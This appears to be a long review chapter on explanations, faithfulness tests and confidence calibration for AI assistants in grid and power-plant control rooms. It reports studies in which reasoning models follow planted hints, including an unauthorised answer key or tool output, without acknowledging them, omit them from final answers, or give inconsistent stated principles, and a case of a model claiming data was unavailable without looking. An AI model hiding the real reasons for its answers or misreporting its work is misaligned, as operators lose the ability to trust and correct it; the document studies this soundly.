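The version without a language model followed all four rules and answered more than three quarters of the routine questions. It failed the tasks that needed two tools in a row and confused wind with solar power in two requests. Whenever it picked the right tool, though, the standard summary contained the required facts. An owner whose operators ask a limited set of questions may not need a language model. In the specimen report, ordinary software could fill in almost every field from a template, and a language model would be useful mainly for follow-up questions.

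### Correct numbers in a wrong answer

The layer prints the numbers itself, so a violation would have required a fault in the layer. This is a strength of the design, but it means the perfect score for numbers mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

The 1,416 runs are not all independent tests. Only 87 of the 118 requests have different wording, and the twelve multi-step tasks all use the same pair of tools. Each task ran three times on each model with output randomness set to zero. Mylonas and colleagues therefore apply their statistical bound on the failure rate only to this benchmark, not to live operation.

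A model can also report a real number that is not the one the operator asked for. The main model chose the wrong tool or arguments in 11 runs. For example, it retrieved the generation forecast when asked for load, or ran the simulation for the neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers had a valid source. An attentive operator could notice the error from the label and the source line, but no operators took part in the tests, so nobody knows how often they would. To address this, the researchers plan to list easily confused data sources so that the assistant asks which one the operator means.

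The approval step has a similar gap. In three runs, the request named two lines, but the model proposed an action for only one. The layer correctly held each proposal until it was approved. But the tests used a program in place of a human operator to give approvals, so they did not measure whether a person would notice the missing line. A busy operator who approves dozens of such requests might miss it.

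The model still writes the words around the numbers, and the number check would not stop it from calling a loading of 97% "comfortable" or giving a false cause for it. In three runs with missing data, the main model told the user that the data was unavailable without looking for it. The claim happened to be true, and the answer contained no unsupported number, so it broke none of the four rules.

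Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, found the same contrast in a model that writes its own numbers. They trained it to produce commands, each with an explanation, for a simulated reactor, a simulated turbine and a small physical generator. The numbers were good. In all 1,200 turbine requests the explanation correctly restated the command, and the reactor explanations predicted the final fuel temperature to within 0.39 °C on average. But the generator explanations described voltages and currents as already measured when the command had not yet taken effect. All 4,500 reactor explanations ended with the same assessment, word for word, so an operator could learn nothing from it about the current situation.

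The layer can't check whether the simulation is right either. The Greek twin divides the measured load equally among its 20 modelled loads, so a load representing a city gets the same demand as one representing a rural area. This could produce unrealistic line loadings, which the layer would still print with the correct unit, time and source. Mylonas and colleagues refer to earlier work for the twin's accuracy. An owner would have to establish that accuracy separately, and would still need a physical check on any action based on the answer.

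Users may still take a verified number as a sign that the whole answer is correct. Solatorio warns of this risk with a similar scheme, which marks a displayed number as verified only if it matches a record in the source data. The scheme's guarantees also depend on how closely the number must match. If the owner allows rounding to whole numbers, "6%" passes as a match for 5.7%. A line at 100.4% of its limit could then appear as 100%, and the operator wouldn't see that it was overloaded.

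### Explanations for power plants

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems, has an assistant at two gas power plants that helps engineers find out why a turbine shut down. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a division of work much like that in the Greek assistant. Fixed software starts from the alarm and traces the signals backwards through the plant's control logic. The language model explains the result and, if simple rules can't classify a question, decides which of eight searches to run. The assistant can't write to the control system.

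In an earlier version, the model planned the search itself. It retrieved different evidence when asked the same question again, and sometimes answered without retrieving any. The fixed search returned the same evidence every time. On 40 questions, each asked three times, the average correctness score rose from 85% to 94%. The questions came from templates and concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, and another language model scored the answers. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the two versions, but not as an error rate for a real plant.

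Fu and Gabriel say that the text may contain errors, and their published example probably includes one. The assistant describes a group of signals, including TNK14HS2_SEL, as "tank level and pressure indicators". But that signal shares the code 14HS with another that the same answer calls a high-speed condition. The model may have read "TNK" as "tank". The user can inspect the retrieved signals, which the model can't alter, next to the text, but a tired engineer investigating a shutdown may read only the text.

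The quality of the source also matters. GE Vernova's first attempt used a vision model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The team then learned from controls engineers that the engineering software could export the same logic as structured data. If the team had kept using the connections extracted from the PDF, the assistant could have quoted them perfectly and still sent engineers to the wrong component.

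In *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Athe, Cittadino and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to explain the advice of NAMAC, a control system that recommends actions to nuclear plant operators. NAMAC already warns operators when the plant is outside the conditions for which its digital twins were trained, but earlier versions of the warning component could explain little. Athe and colleagues would convert the knowledge behind the twins into a graph of linked facts, which the language model would draw on when an operator asks why NAMAC recommends an action. They describe only the design and report no measurements or tests with operators. The graph should help the model keep to documented facts about the plant, but a documented reason for an action could differ from the calculation that led NAMAC to recommend it.

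### Summaries of attributions

Several projects use a language model to put post-hoc attributions into words. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) use one to turn SHAP and LIME results into five bullet points for people without technical training. One of their applications is a neural network that detects faults in a power system from three currents and three voltages. They measured the network's accuracy (99%) and checked whether the SHAP values were stable and added up to the network's output. They did not score the generated text, and no operators or other users took part. In their prompt, they ask the language model for "concerning patterns or biases", which encourages it to go beyond the figures it receives.

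People can misread attributions too. In one misclassified case, the network's score for a fault started at 0.445 and the SHAP values added up to −0.45, so the score fell to about zero, meaning "no fault". But Nanduri and colleagues write that the contributions seemed to point to a fault. Their numbers are all correct, so a check like the Greek assistant's would not catch the error.

A good summary can make matters worse if the attribution is wrong. *AXIS*, a master's dissertation (Dutta, 2025), tested explanations of alarms with data from a water-treatment test plant. One staged attack manipulated two sensors to cause a chemical overdose, but the attribution method attributed the alarm to a third sensor. The language model then wrote a confident account of a minor disturbance in conductivity and missed the attack. When Dutta gave it the three highest-ranked sensors instead of one, the model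 identified the important change. Owners should therefore give the model several candidate sensors, along with how strongly the data supports each.

Dutta also asked six people with little or no experience of industrial control to rate the explanations. They gave the most elaborate version 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness. However, the examples came only from attacks for which the attribution was right, so the ratings don't show whether the participants would have distrusted a misleading explanation.

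In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) asked only three energy professionals to answer questions about forecasts of a building's electricity use, using a conversational assistant and an ordinary dashboard. They got all the answers right with the assistant and 93% with the dashboard, a difference of one answer given five questions per person. All three preferred the assistant, but they rated it more cautiously for trust than for ease of use.

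Fu and Gabriel could not measure how the assistant at the two gas plants affected operators because site rules keep usage data inside the plants. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators' work with and without the Greek assistant in a simulated control room, and to test whether operators notice when an answer comes from the wrong source.

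## How can anyone tell whether a stated reason is the real one?

The specimen report gives the loss of the Aster–Dale line and unexpectedly high solar output as the reasons for opening the coupler. Both are plausible, but neither is the real reason if the software merely copied what operators did on similar days. Someone has to experiment on the software to find out, because reading the report more carefully won't settle it.

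### Changing the cited factor

The most direct experiment is to change the factor that supposedly led to the decision and run the software again. An engineer could put Aster–Dale back into service in a copy of the input data, recalculate the flows so the readings stay consistent, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the software still recommends opening the coupler, the loss of Aster–Dale wasn't necessary for that recommendation. The entry could still be partly right, because the extra solar power might cause the overload by itself, so the engineer should change the factors one at a time and then together.

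If the recommendation does change, the factor made a difference in this case, but the engineer still doesn't know how. A program that copies operators would also pass this test if it had learned that they open the coupler whenever Aster–Dale is out. To distinguish it from a program that compares loadings, the engineer needs a case in which the two would recommend different actions, such as one in which Aster–Elm is already so full that opening the coupler would overload it. The program that compares loadings would then recommend something else, while the one that copies operators would probably still recommend opening the coupler.

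Users can also ask a language model what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models judge from a few details whether a person earned over $50,000, a house cost over $1.5 million or a patient had heart disease. They then asked each model what would have changed its decision and tested the answer in a fresh conversation. They also had each model judge every possible combination of details, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed.

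When the models could propose any change, they nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In a control room, an operator who asked for any change that would have kept the coupler closed might be told that having no solar output at all would have done so, which is true but useless. If the operator asked for the smallest change, the answer might be that 5 MW less would have been enough. That would be useful to know, but it is quite possibly false.

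Developers have since replaced those models, and larger models tend to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten older open models of different sizes on film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the share of proposed edits that reversed the model's decision rose by 12 percentage points. In one version of the experiment, the model first had to name the key words behind its decision and then edit them. This made its explanations more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the decision less often.

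### Removing inputs in order of importance

Engineers can test an attribution's ranking of the inputs by removing them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. In the fictitious pump model used earlier to illustrate Shapley values, vibration ranked first, temperature second and load third. Removing vibration lowers the risk score from 70 to 30, and removing temperature as well lowers it to 10, the score when nothing is known. If load is removed first, then temperature, then vibration, the score falls to 60, then 40, then 10. The ranking passes the test because the score falls fastest in the stated order.

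A pass shows that the top-ranked inputs affect the output more than the lowest-ranked ones. The test doesn't check any claim about how the inputs work together, and most of the specimen's "Reason" entry contains no ranking to test.

A correct ranking can also fail the test. If a model uses the higher of two thermometer readings and both thermometers show 300 °C, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model depends on the pair. If the test fills in removed readings the same way the attribution method did, it may repeat that method's mistake instead of exposing it.

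### Predicting the next decision

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the system will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model decided cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decisions. Five other language models then predicted its decision in a second case that usually differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

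$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *a* is the share of correct predictions. If it rises from 80% to 84%, the explanations have removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 20%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by two or three points for the others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still produced roughly 90% of the gain, even though those models had no access to the real reasons. An explanation can therefore pass this test mainly because it is a sensible account of the task.

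Some explanations were misleading. All five predictors were wrong after reading 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and it cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The researchers warn that an average gain may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

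Explanations may help people predict an AI's answers less than they help language models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 is an old model and the questions were general knowledge, so infrastructure owners would need to repeat the test with their own operators. They could show an operator several of the AI's reports, then a new situation from the archive, and ask what the AI will recommend.

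### Explanations with a guarantee

All of these tests sample the model's behaviour, so they can miss an exception. A formal explanation comes with a proof. It is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are within their permitted ranges. *Slice and Explain* (2026) gives a standard definition. Take a model *N* with current input values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, a range from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ for each input, and a decision *c*. A set of inputs *X* is sufficient if

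$$N(v'_1,\dots,v'_n)=c \quad \text{for all } v'_i\in[l_i,u_i] \text{ with } v'_j=v_j \text{ whenever } j\in X$$

The set is an explanation if it is sufficient and stops being sufficient when any input is dropped.

Suppose a simple alarm uses vibration, temperature and load, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It doubles the vibration, adds the other two, and sounds if the total is 16 or more. The current values are 9, 9 and 8, so the total is 35.

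| Values held fixed | Lowest possible total | Alarm guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 18 | Yes |
| Temperature and load | 17 | Yes |
| Temperature | 9 | No |
| Load | 8 | No |

Vibration alone explains the alarm, and so do temperature and load together. The usual procedure starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one by one. Dropping vibration first leaves temperature and load, while dropping load and then temperature leaves vibration, the smallest explanation. Two correct programs could therefore give an operator different reasons for the same alarm.

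The operator can't learn from either reason how to stop the alarm. If vibration fell to zero, temperature and load would keep the total at 17, and the alarm would stay on. "Vibration" would therefore fail the test of changing the cited factor, even though it is a proven explanation. A formal explanation identifies factors that are enough to produce a decision, but the same decision could be reached without them.

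The guarantee also depends on how far the inputs are allowed to vary. Methods such as *FAME* (2026) cover only a limited region around the current readings. If each value in the example could move by at most one point, the total could not fall below 31. The alarm would then sound with no inputs held fixed, so the smallest explanation would be an empty list. An owner who receives a short formal explanation should ask how far the proof allowed the other inputs to vary.

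Even one check of this kind can be very slow for a neural network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the check is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Dropping inputs one by one takes one check per input, or 100 checks for 100 sensors. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still, because 100 sensors can be combined into about 10³⁰ different subsets. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network's output ranges contain every output of the original, so an explanation proved for the smaller network also holds for the full one.

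Additive models are an exception, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). The basic kind adds up a separate contribution from each input, as the alarm does. The alarm's total is 19 above its threshold. Load can lower it by at most 8 and temperature by at most 9, or 17 together, so the total stays above the threshold as long as vibration is fixed. An engineer can find this by sorting three numbers. This gives an owner who wants formal explanations a reason to choose an additive model at the start.

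Language models have billions of parameters and accept almost any text, so researchers can't prove how they behave over a fixed set of sensor ranges and have to rely on experiments.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reveals what drove the answer, researchers plant a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported an early experiment of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

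Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and justified each answer. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one commercial model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

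Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, most of them current at the start of 2026. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was an answer key obtained without authorisation. The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models and depended little on model size.

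The models' explanations were least likely to mention a hint that the models had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and did so in only 35.5% of cases. A control-room assistant might likewise repeat the previous day's recommendation because it is still in the conversation, but cite current line loadings as the reason.

These percentages depend heavily on the method, so an owner shouldn't treat any of them as a fixed property of a model. A second way of classifying the same runs gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

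Operators usually read the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Using a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer may also leave out the hint because nobody asked for it. Either way, owners should keep the reasoning in the log if the vendor provides it.

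The source of a hint can also affect whether a model follows it without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compares hints in the user's message with hints in a tool's output. All 15 models tested were more likely to follow a hint without saying so when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An assistant for operators gets much of its information from software tools, so if a faulty database steers a recommendation, the written reasoning may give no sign of it.

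Long reasoning doesn't show that a stated reason is the real one either. In 100 examples from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a hint left the number of reasoning steps about the same, but far fewer of the steps affected the answer, and most had no effect.

### Looking inside the network

If the text can't be trusted, engineers can try to read the reasons from the network's internal signals. One method, called probing, uses a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from those signals while the model is still writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that used probes and found models settling on an answer early, then continuing to write reasoning. This is evidence that the later steps didn't produce the answer, but it doesn't show what did.

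In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small, one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. He then picked the six neurons in one late layer whose average activity had changed most, and silenced them by setting their output to zero. Training had raised the quality score for the model's answers from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139.

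Lee concludes that the six neurons form a circuit that carries expert knowledge, and he presents the method as a route to "nuclear-grade" assurance, but his results support much less. Silencing the neurons removed only about 9% of what training had added. Lee reports no comparison with six randomly chosen neurons, so silencing any six might have done similar damage. The score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, not whether the answer is true, as Lee acknowledges. He also assigns roles such as "procedural logic" to single neurons based on a few changed answers.

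The study also did not ask the model for reasons, so it could not test whether any were faithful. Lee suggests a dashboard that shows operators which of these circuits are active. It could show an operator that neuron 176 had fired, but not whether the loss of a pump had affected the model's recommendation. To check that, an engineer would have to find the signal that represents the pump, alter it inside the network and see whether the recommendation changed. This again tests a reason by changing the cited factor, but it would require access to the network that many vendors don't give.

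### Is a checked explanation good enough?

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that a model can remain opaque and still give explanations sufficient for design decisions or certification. They propose checking explanations against conservation laws and other known physics, and treating unstable attributions as a sign of uncertainty. They outline this framework but do not test it on a system awaiting approval. They also warn that explanations that imitate human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding.

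The argument largely holds for the specimen report. Ordinary software can confirm the facts under "Reason" and recalculate the loadings with the coupler open. If the facts are right and the other checks pass, opening the coupler is a reasonable decision even if the AI proposed it out of habit. The operator is approving a single action, and the grid will respond the same way whatever the AI's reasons were.

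However, checking the facts in an explanation doesn't reveal what it leaves out. In the hint experiments, a model could list true statements but omit the one thing that had changed its answer. The real reason also matters more when the AI acts by itself, because nobody looks at each case and the owner has to predict how the AI will behave in new situations. A program that has learned to open the coupler routinely may do well until someone builds a new line that makes opening it the wrong action.

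Engineers also need the real reason after a mistake. If the report attributes the mistake to solar output and they improve the solar forecast, the habit will still be there the next time Aster–Dale trips.

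## What does a stated confidence mean, and how is it checked?

The 85% in the specimen report is the probability of an overload if nobody acts. An operator might misread it as the chance that opening the coupler will work, or as a sign that the software has processed data from many afternoons like this one. There can be good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

| What "80%" refers to | Meaning in the specimen | How to check it |
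|---|---|---|
| The forecast | The line overloads in 80% of such cases if nobody acts | Count how often the overload occurs |
| The action | Opening the coupler keeps the line within its limit in 80% of such cases | Count how often it does so when operators open the coupler |
| Familiarity | The situation resembles the training data, on a scale the developer chose | Test whether errors grow as the score falls |

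The forecast is hard to check because operators can act on it. If the operator opens the coupler, the overload doesn't happen, and nobody can observe whether it would have. Counting only the occasions when operators did nothing would skew the record, because they probably ignore the forecasts they find least convincing. The owner has to rerun the hours when operators acted in a simulation that leaves out their action. A record such as the specimen's "178 of 212" should therefore state how many of its entries come from simulation.

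*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates familiarity, which isn't a probability, from ordinary risk in an agent that controls a simulated local grid. Several neural networks each predict a range of possible results for the agent's action. If they all predict the same wide range, the result depends on chance events such as passing clouds, and more training won't narrow the range much. If their ranges differ, the networks haven't learned enough about the situation.

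Standard statistical detectors recognised unfamiliar conditions about as well as this method, but they did not help predict how badly the agent would perform. The networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss in performance, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the detectors' scores. Many unfamiliar situations are harmless, so it is not enough for an operator to know that the readings look unusual.

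### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

Confidence is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims made at 80% prove right about 80% of the time. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models, use two common measures, the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 \qquad \text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

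*p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the ECE, forecasts are grouped by similar stated probability. Group *b* has *n_b* forecasts, an average stated probability of *p̄_b* and an observed frequency of *ȳ_b*. Lower is better for both measures.

Take ten fictitious overload forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Overloads | Squared errors |
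|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The Brier score is 2.20/10 = 0.22. The forecasts at 20% came true 20% of the time, but those at 80% came true only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2. Half the forecasts were at 80%, so the ECE is half of that gap, or 0.10.

Suppose a second program gives a 40% chance of overload every time. Overloads occurred in four of the ten cases, so its ECE is zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish dangerous hours from safe ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first program's, but an owner who compared only the ECE would still buy it.

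Ten cases are far too few to assess a stated confidence reliably. With the specimen's 212 forecasts, chance could move the observed rate by about five percentage points either way, so 84% is consistent with a stated 85%. With 20 forecasts, the margin would be about 16 points. Both margins assume that the cases are independent, but a dozen forecasts about the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

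### Why most alarms can be false

The detector described earlier catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. If a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 0.001}{0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 0.09$$

A vendor can truthfully advertise 99% detection for a product whose alarms are wrong ten times out of eleven.

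The same problem can make a confidence figure wrong at the plant even if it was well calibrated in the laboratory. Because real faults are scarce, developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of faulty and healthy examples. On such data, an alarm from this detector would be right 99% of the time. If the software still displays 99% at the plant, the operator sees a figure eleven times too high. The owner has to adjust the figure to the site's fault rate.

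Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to only 9.1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of healthy hours would raise it to about 50%. If a second detector of the same quality made independent errors, an alarm from both would be real about 91% of the time. Two programs that read the same faulty sensor don't meet that condition, because they will make the same mistake.

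### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's output into a range, or a set of answers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any model but needs *n* past cases that played no part in training. The engineer gives each case a score *s* that is larger the further the prediction was from the truth. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the standard construction. For an allowed error rate *α*,

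$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest score}, \qquad C(x)=\{y: s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

*C*(*x*) is the set of answers that remain possible for a new case *x*.

Suppose an owner has 99 past forecasts of line loading and wants 90% coverage. The owner scores each forecast by the absolute difference between forecast and measured loading, sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is six percentage points, a new forecast of 94% becomes a range from 88% to 100%.

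The proof assumes that the new case is like the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A bad model still gets 90% coverage, but its range is wide. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 old cases, and 99.9% requires at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives an unlimited range.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. *AEGIS* (2026), which applies the method to robots, notes that it may not hold for the difficult ones. If ten hours out of 100 are stormy, a range that is right 90% of the time could be wrong in every stormy hour. Calibrating calm and stormy hours separately addresses this if the owner has records of enough storms.

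A guarantee for an alarm can limit false alarms or missed failures, and it matters which. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) use successful runs to set alarm thresholds for robots. This limits false alarms, but an alarm that never sounds would meet the same guarantee. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the rate of failures that come without a warning, and lets the user choose how far ahead the warning must come. That is closer to what a control room needs. But evidence about missed failures has to come from episodes that contain failures, and for a power grid those come mostly from simulators.

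### When conditions change

All of these guarantees require exchangeable cases, meaning that the new case could swap places with any old one without changing the statistics. A rule change such as Swissgrid's new pricing rule can violate this requirement, because errors recorded under the old rule show little about how market participants behave under the new one. Stanton, Liu and colleagues list time series that change and data collected by AI agents among the cases where exchangeability fails. An active AI affects its own future readings, so replacing the controller changes the data. Successive readings also resemble one another, and ninety-nine measurements taken five minutes apart cover only about eight hours, perhaps a single day's weather.

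Engineers can reduce the problem by treating whole days or episodes as single cases and by recalibrating on recent data. But recalibration helps only after some errors have occurred, and a short recent record gives a less precise threshold. Katz and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption in simulations and found that the rate of failures without warning rose fairly gradually. That is encouraging, but a different change could have a different effect. *AEGIS* reports how often its alarm actually sounded instead of relying on the target rate, and owners should ask vendors for this measured rate.

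*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses changes caused by a new controller, but not changes in the outside world. Engineers use data from an existing safe controller to calibrate a limit on how far the new one may depart from it at a given level of risk.

A stricter guarantee can make a system less useful. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a 95% guarantee made a simulated agent only slightly more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. With stricter guarantees, the agent failed less often but was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer missions. Similarly, a forecast that loading will be between 60% and 130% is probably true, but an operator can't base a decision on it.

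### Confidence from language models

A language model will state its confidence as a percentage if asked, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. The training text contains many examples of people sounding sure or unsure, but it does not record how often the model is right.

ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.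 More reasoning generally helped. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting. Since the Brier score also rewards correct answers, these figures don't measure calibration alone.

Software can also calculate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares stated percentages and hedging words with the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and with how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their word probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence did.

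In some models, though, stated confidence has outperformed word probabilities, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), and no way of asking for it is always best. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that rewording the request doesn't reliably fix overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with repeated samples can help. Training can improve or worsen calibration. *Position* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can make it worse.

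*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models to state better-calibrated confidence. In one test, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, kept the most common one and averaged the confidence stated with it. The extra training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on problems like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. The error was still almost twice as large on unfamiliar problems, where an operator most needs the stated confidence to be right.

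Agreement between repeated samples can be misleading in a control room, because a model may draw the same wrong conclusion from a faulty sensor every time. A separate model, trained on records of when the main one succeeded or failed, can learn to recognize such errors if the records contain them. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* uses a predictor of this kind to stop a robot when success looks unlikely. Most comparisons of language models' confidence measures use exam-style questions, so a plant's owner would have to repeat them on the plant's own archive.

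It is safest to have forecasting software calculate the specimen report's 85% figure and the language model only repeat it. A verification layer like the Greek grid assistant's would enforce this.

### Calling for help before failing

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if low confidence never changes what it does. In 2021, RTE, which owns the French high-voltage grid, held a competition on this problem in which agents had to run a simulated grid and warn an operator before they failed.

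*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of a test in which AI agents ran a simulated power grid. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-node test network. Each agent ran it for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. A week ended in failure if any customers lost power. An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and the agent also had to name which of three areas was in trouble.

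The rules gave each agent an "attention budget" to limit how often it could sound the alarm. Each alarm used one point, and the agent regained 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. The operator was imaginary, so the budget was assumed rather than measured from people.

| Result of the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Failure after a valid alarm | Up to 100, with the most for 35 minutes' notice; one third less for naming the wrong area |
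| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30% of the total score and the cost of running the grid 70%. The competition attracted 100 participants. The winning agent scored 51.94 for alarms, the runner-up scored 31.17, and the fifth-place agent scored below zero. The top two each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Most of the misses were alarms that came too late, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line.

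Marot and colleagues give the timing factor as 1 − |35 − *t*|/25, where *t* is the notice in minutes, but the individual published scores fit only if the fraction is squared. With that correction, the scores imply that the winner named the right area in only one of its five valid alarms, and the runner-up in none of its four. Some of the good timing was luck, because the agents had used up their budgets and couldn't send a later alarm.

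The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 alarms for eight failures over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running. Some of the alarms may have been reasonable warnings of trouble that the agent then resolved, but an operator would have dropped other work for each one.

Better agents can be harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues added a simple alarm to an agent that did nothing, and the alarm gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. Simulating possible line losses in advance raised this to 21. With a capable agent, the same two alarms gave valid warnings in only 10 and 13 scenarios, respectively. The capable agent solved the easy problems, so the remaining failures were ones a simple rule couldn't predict.

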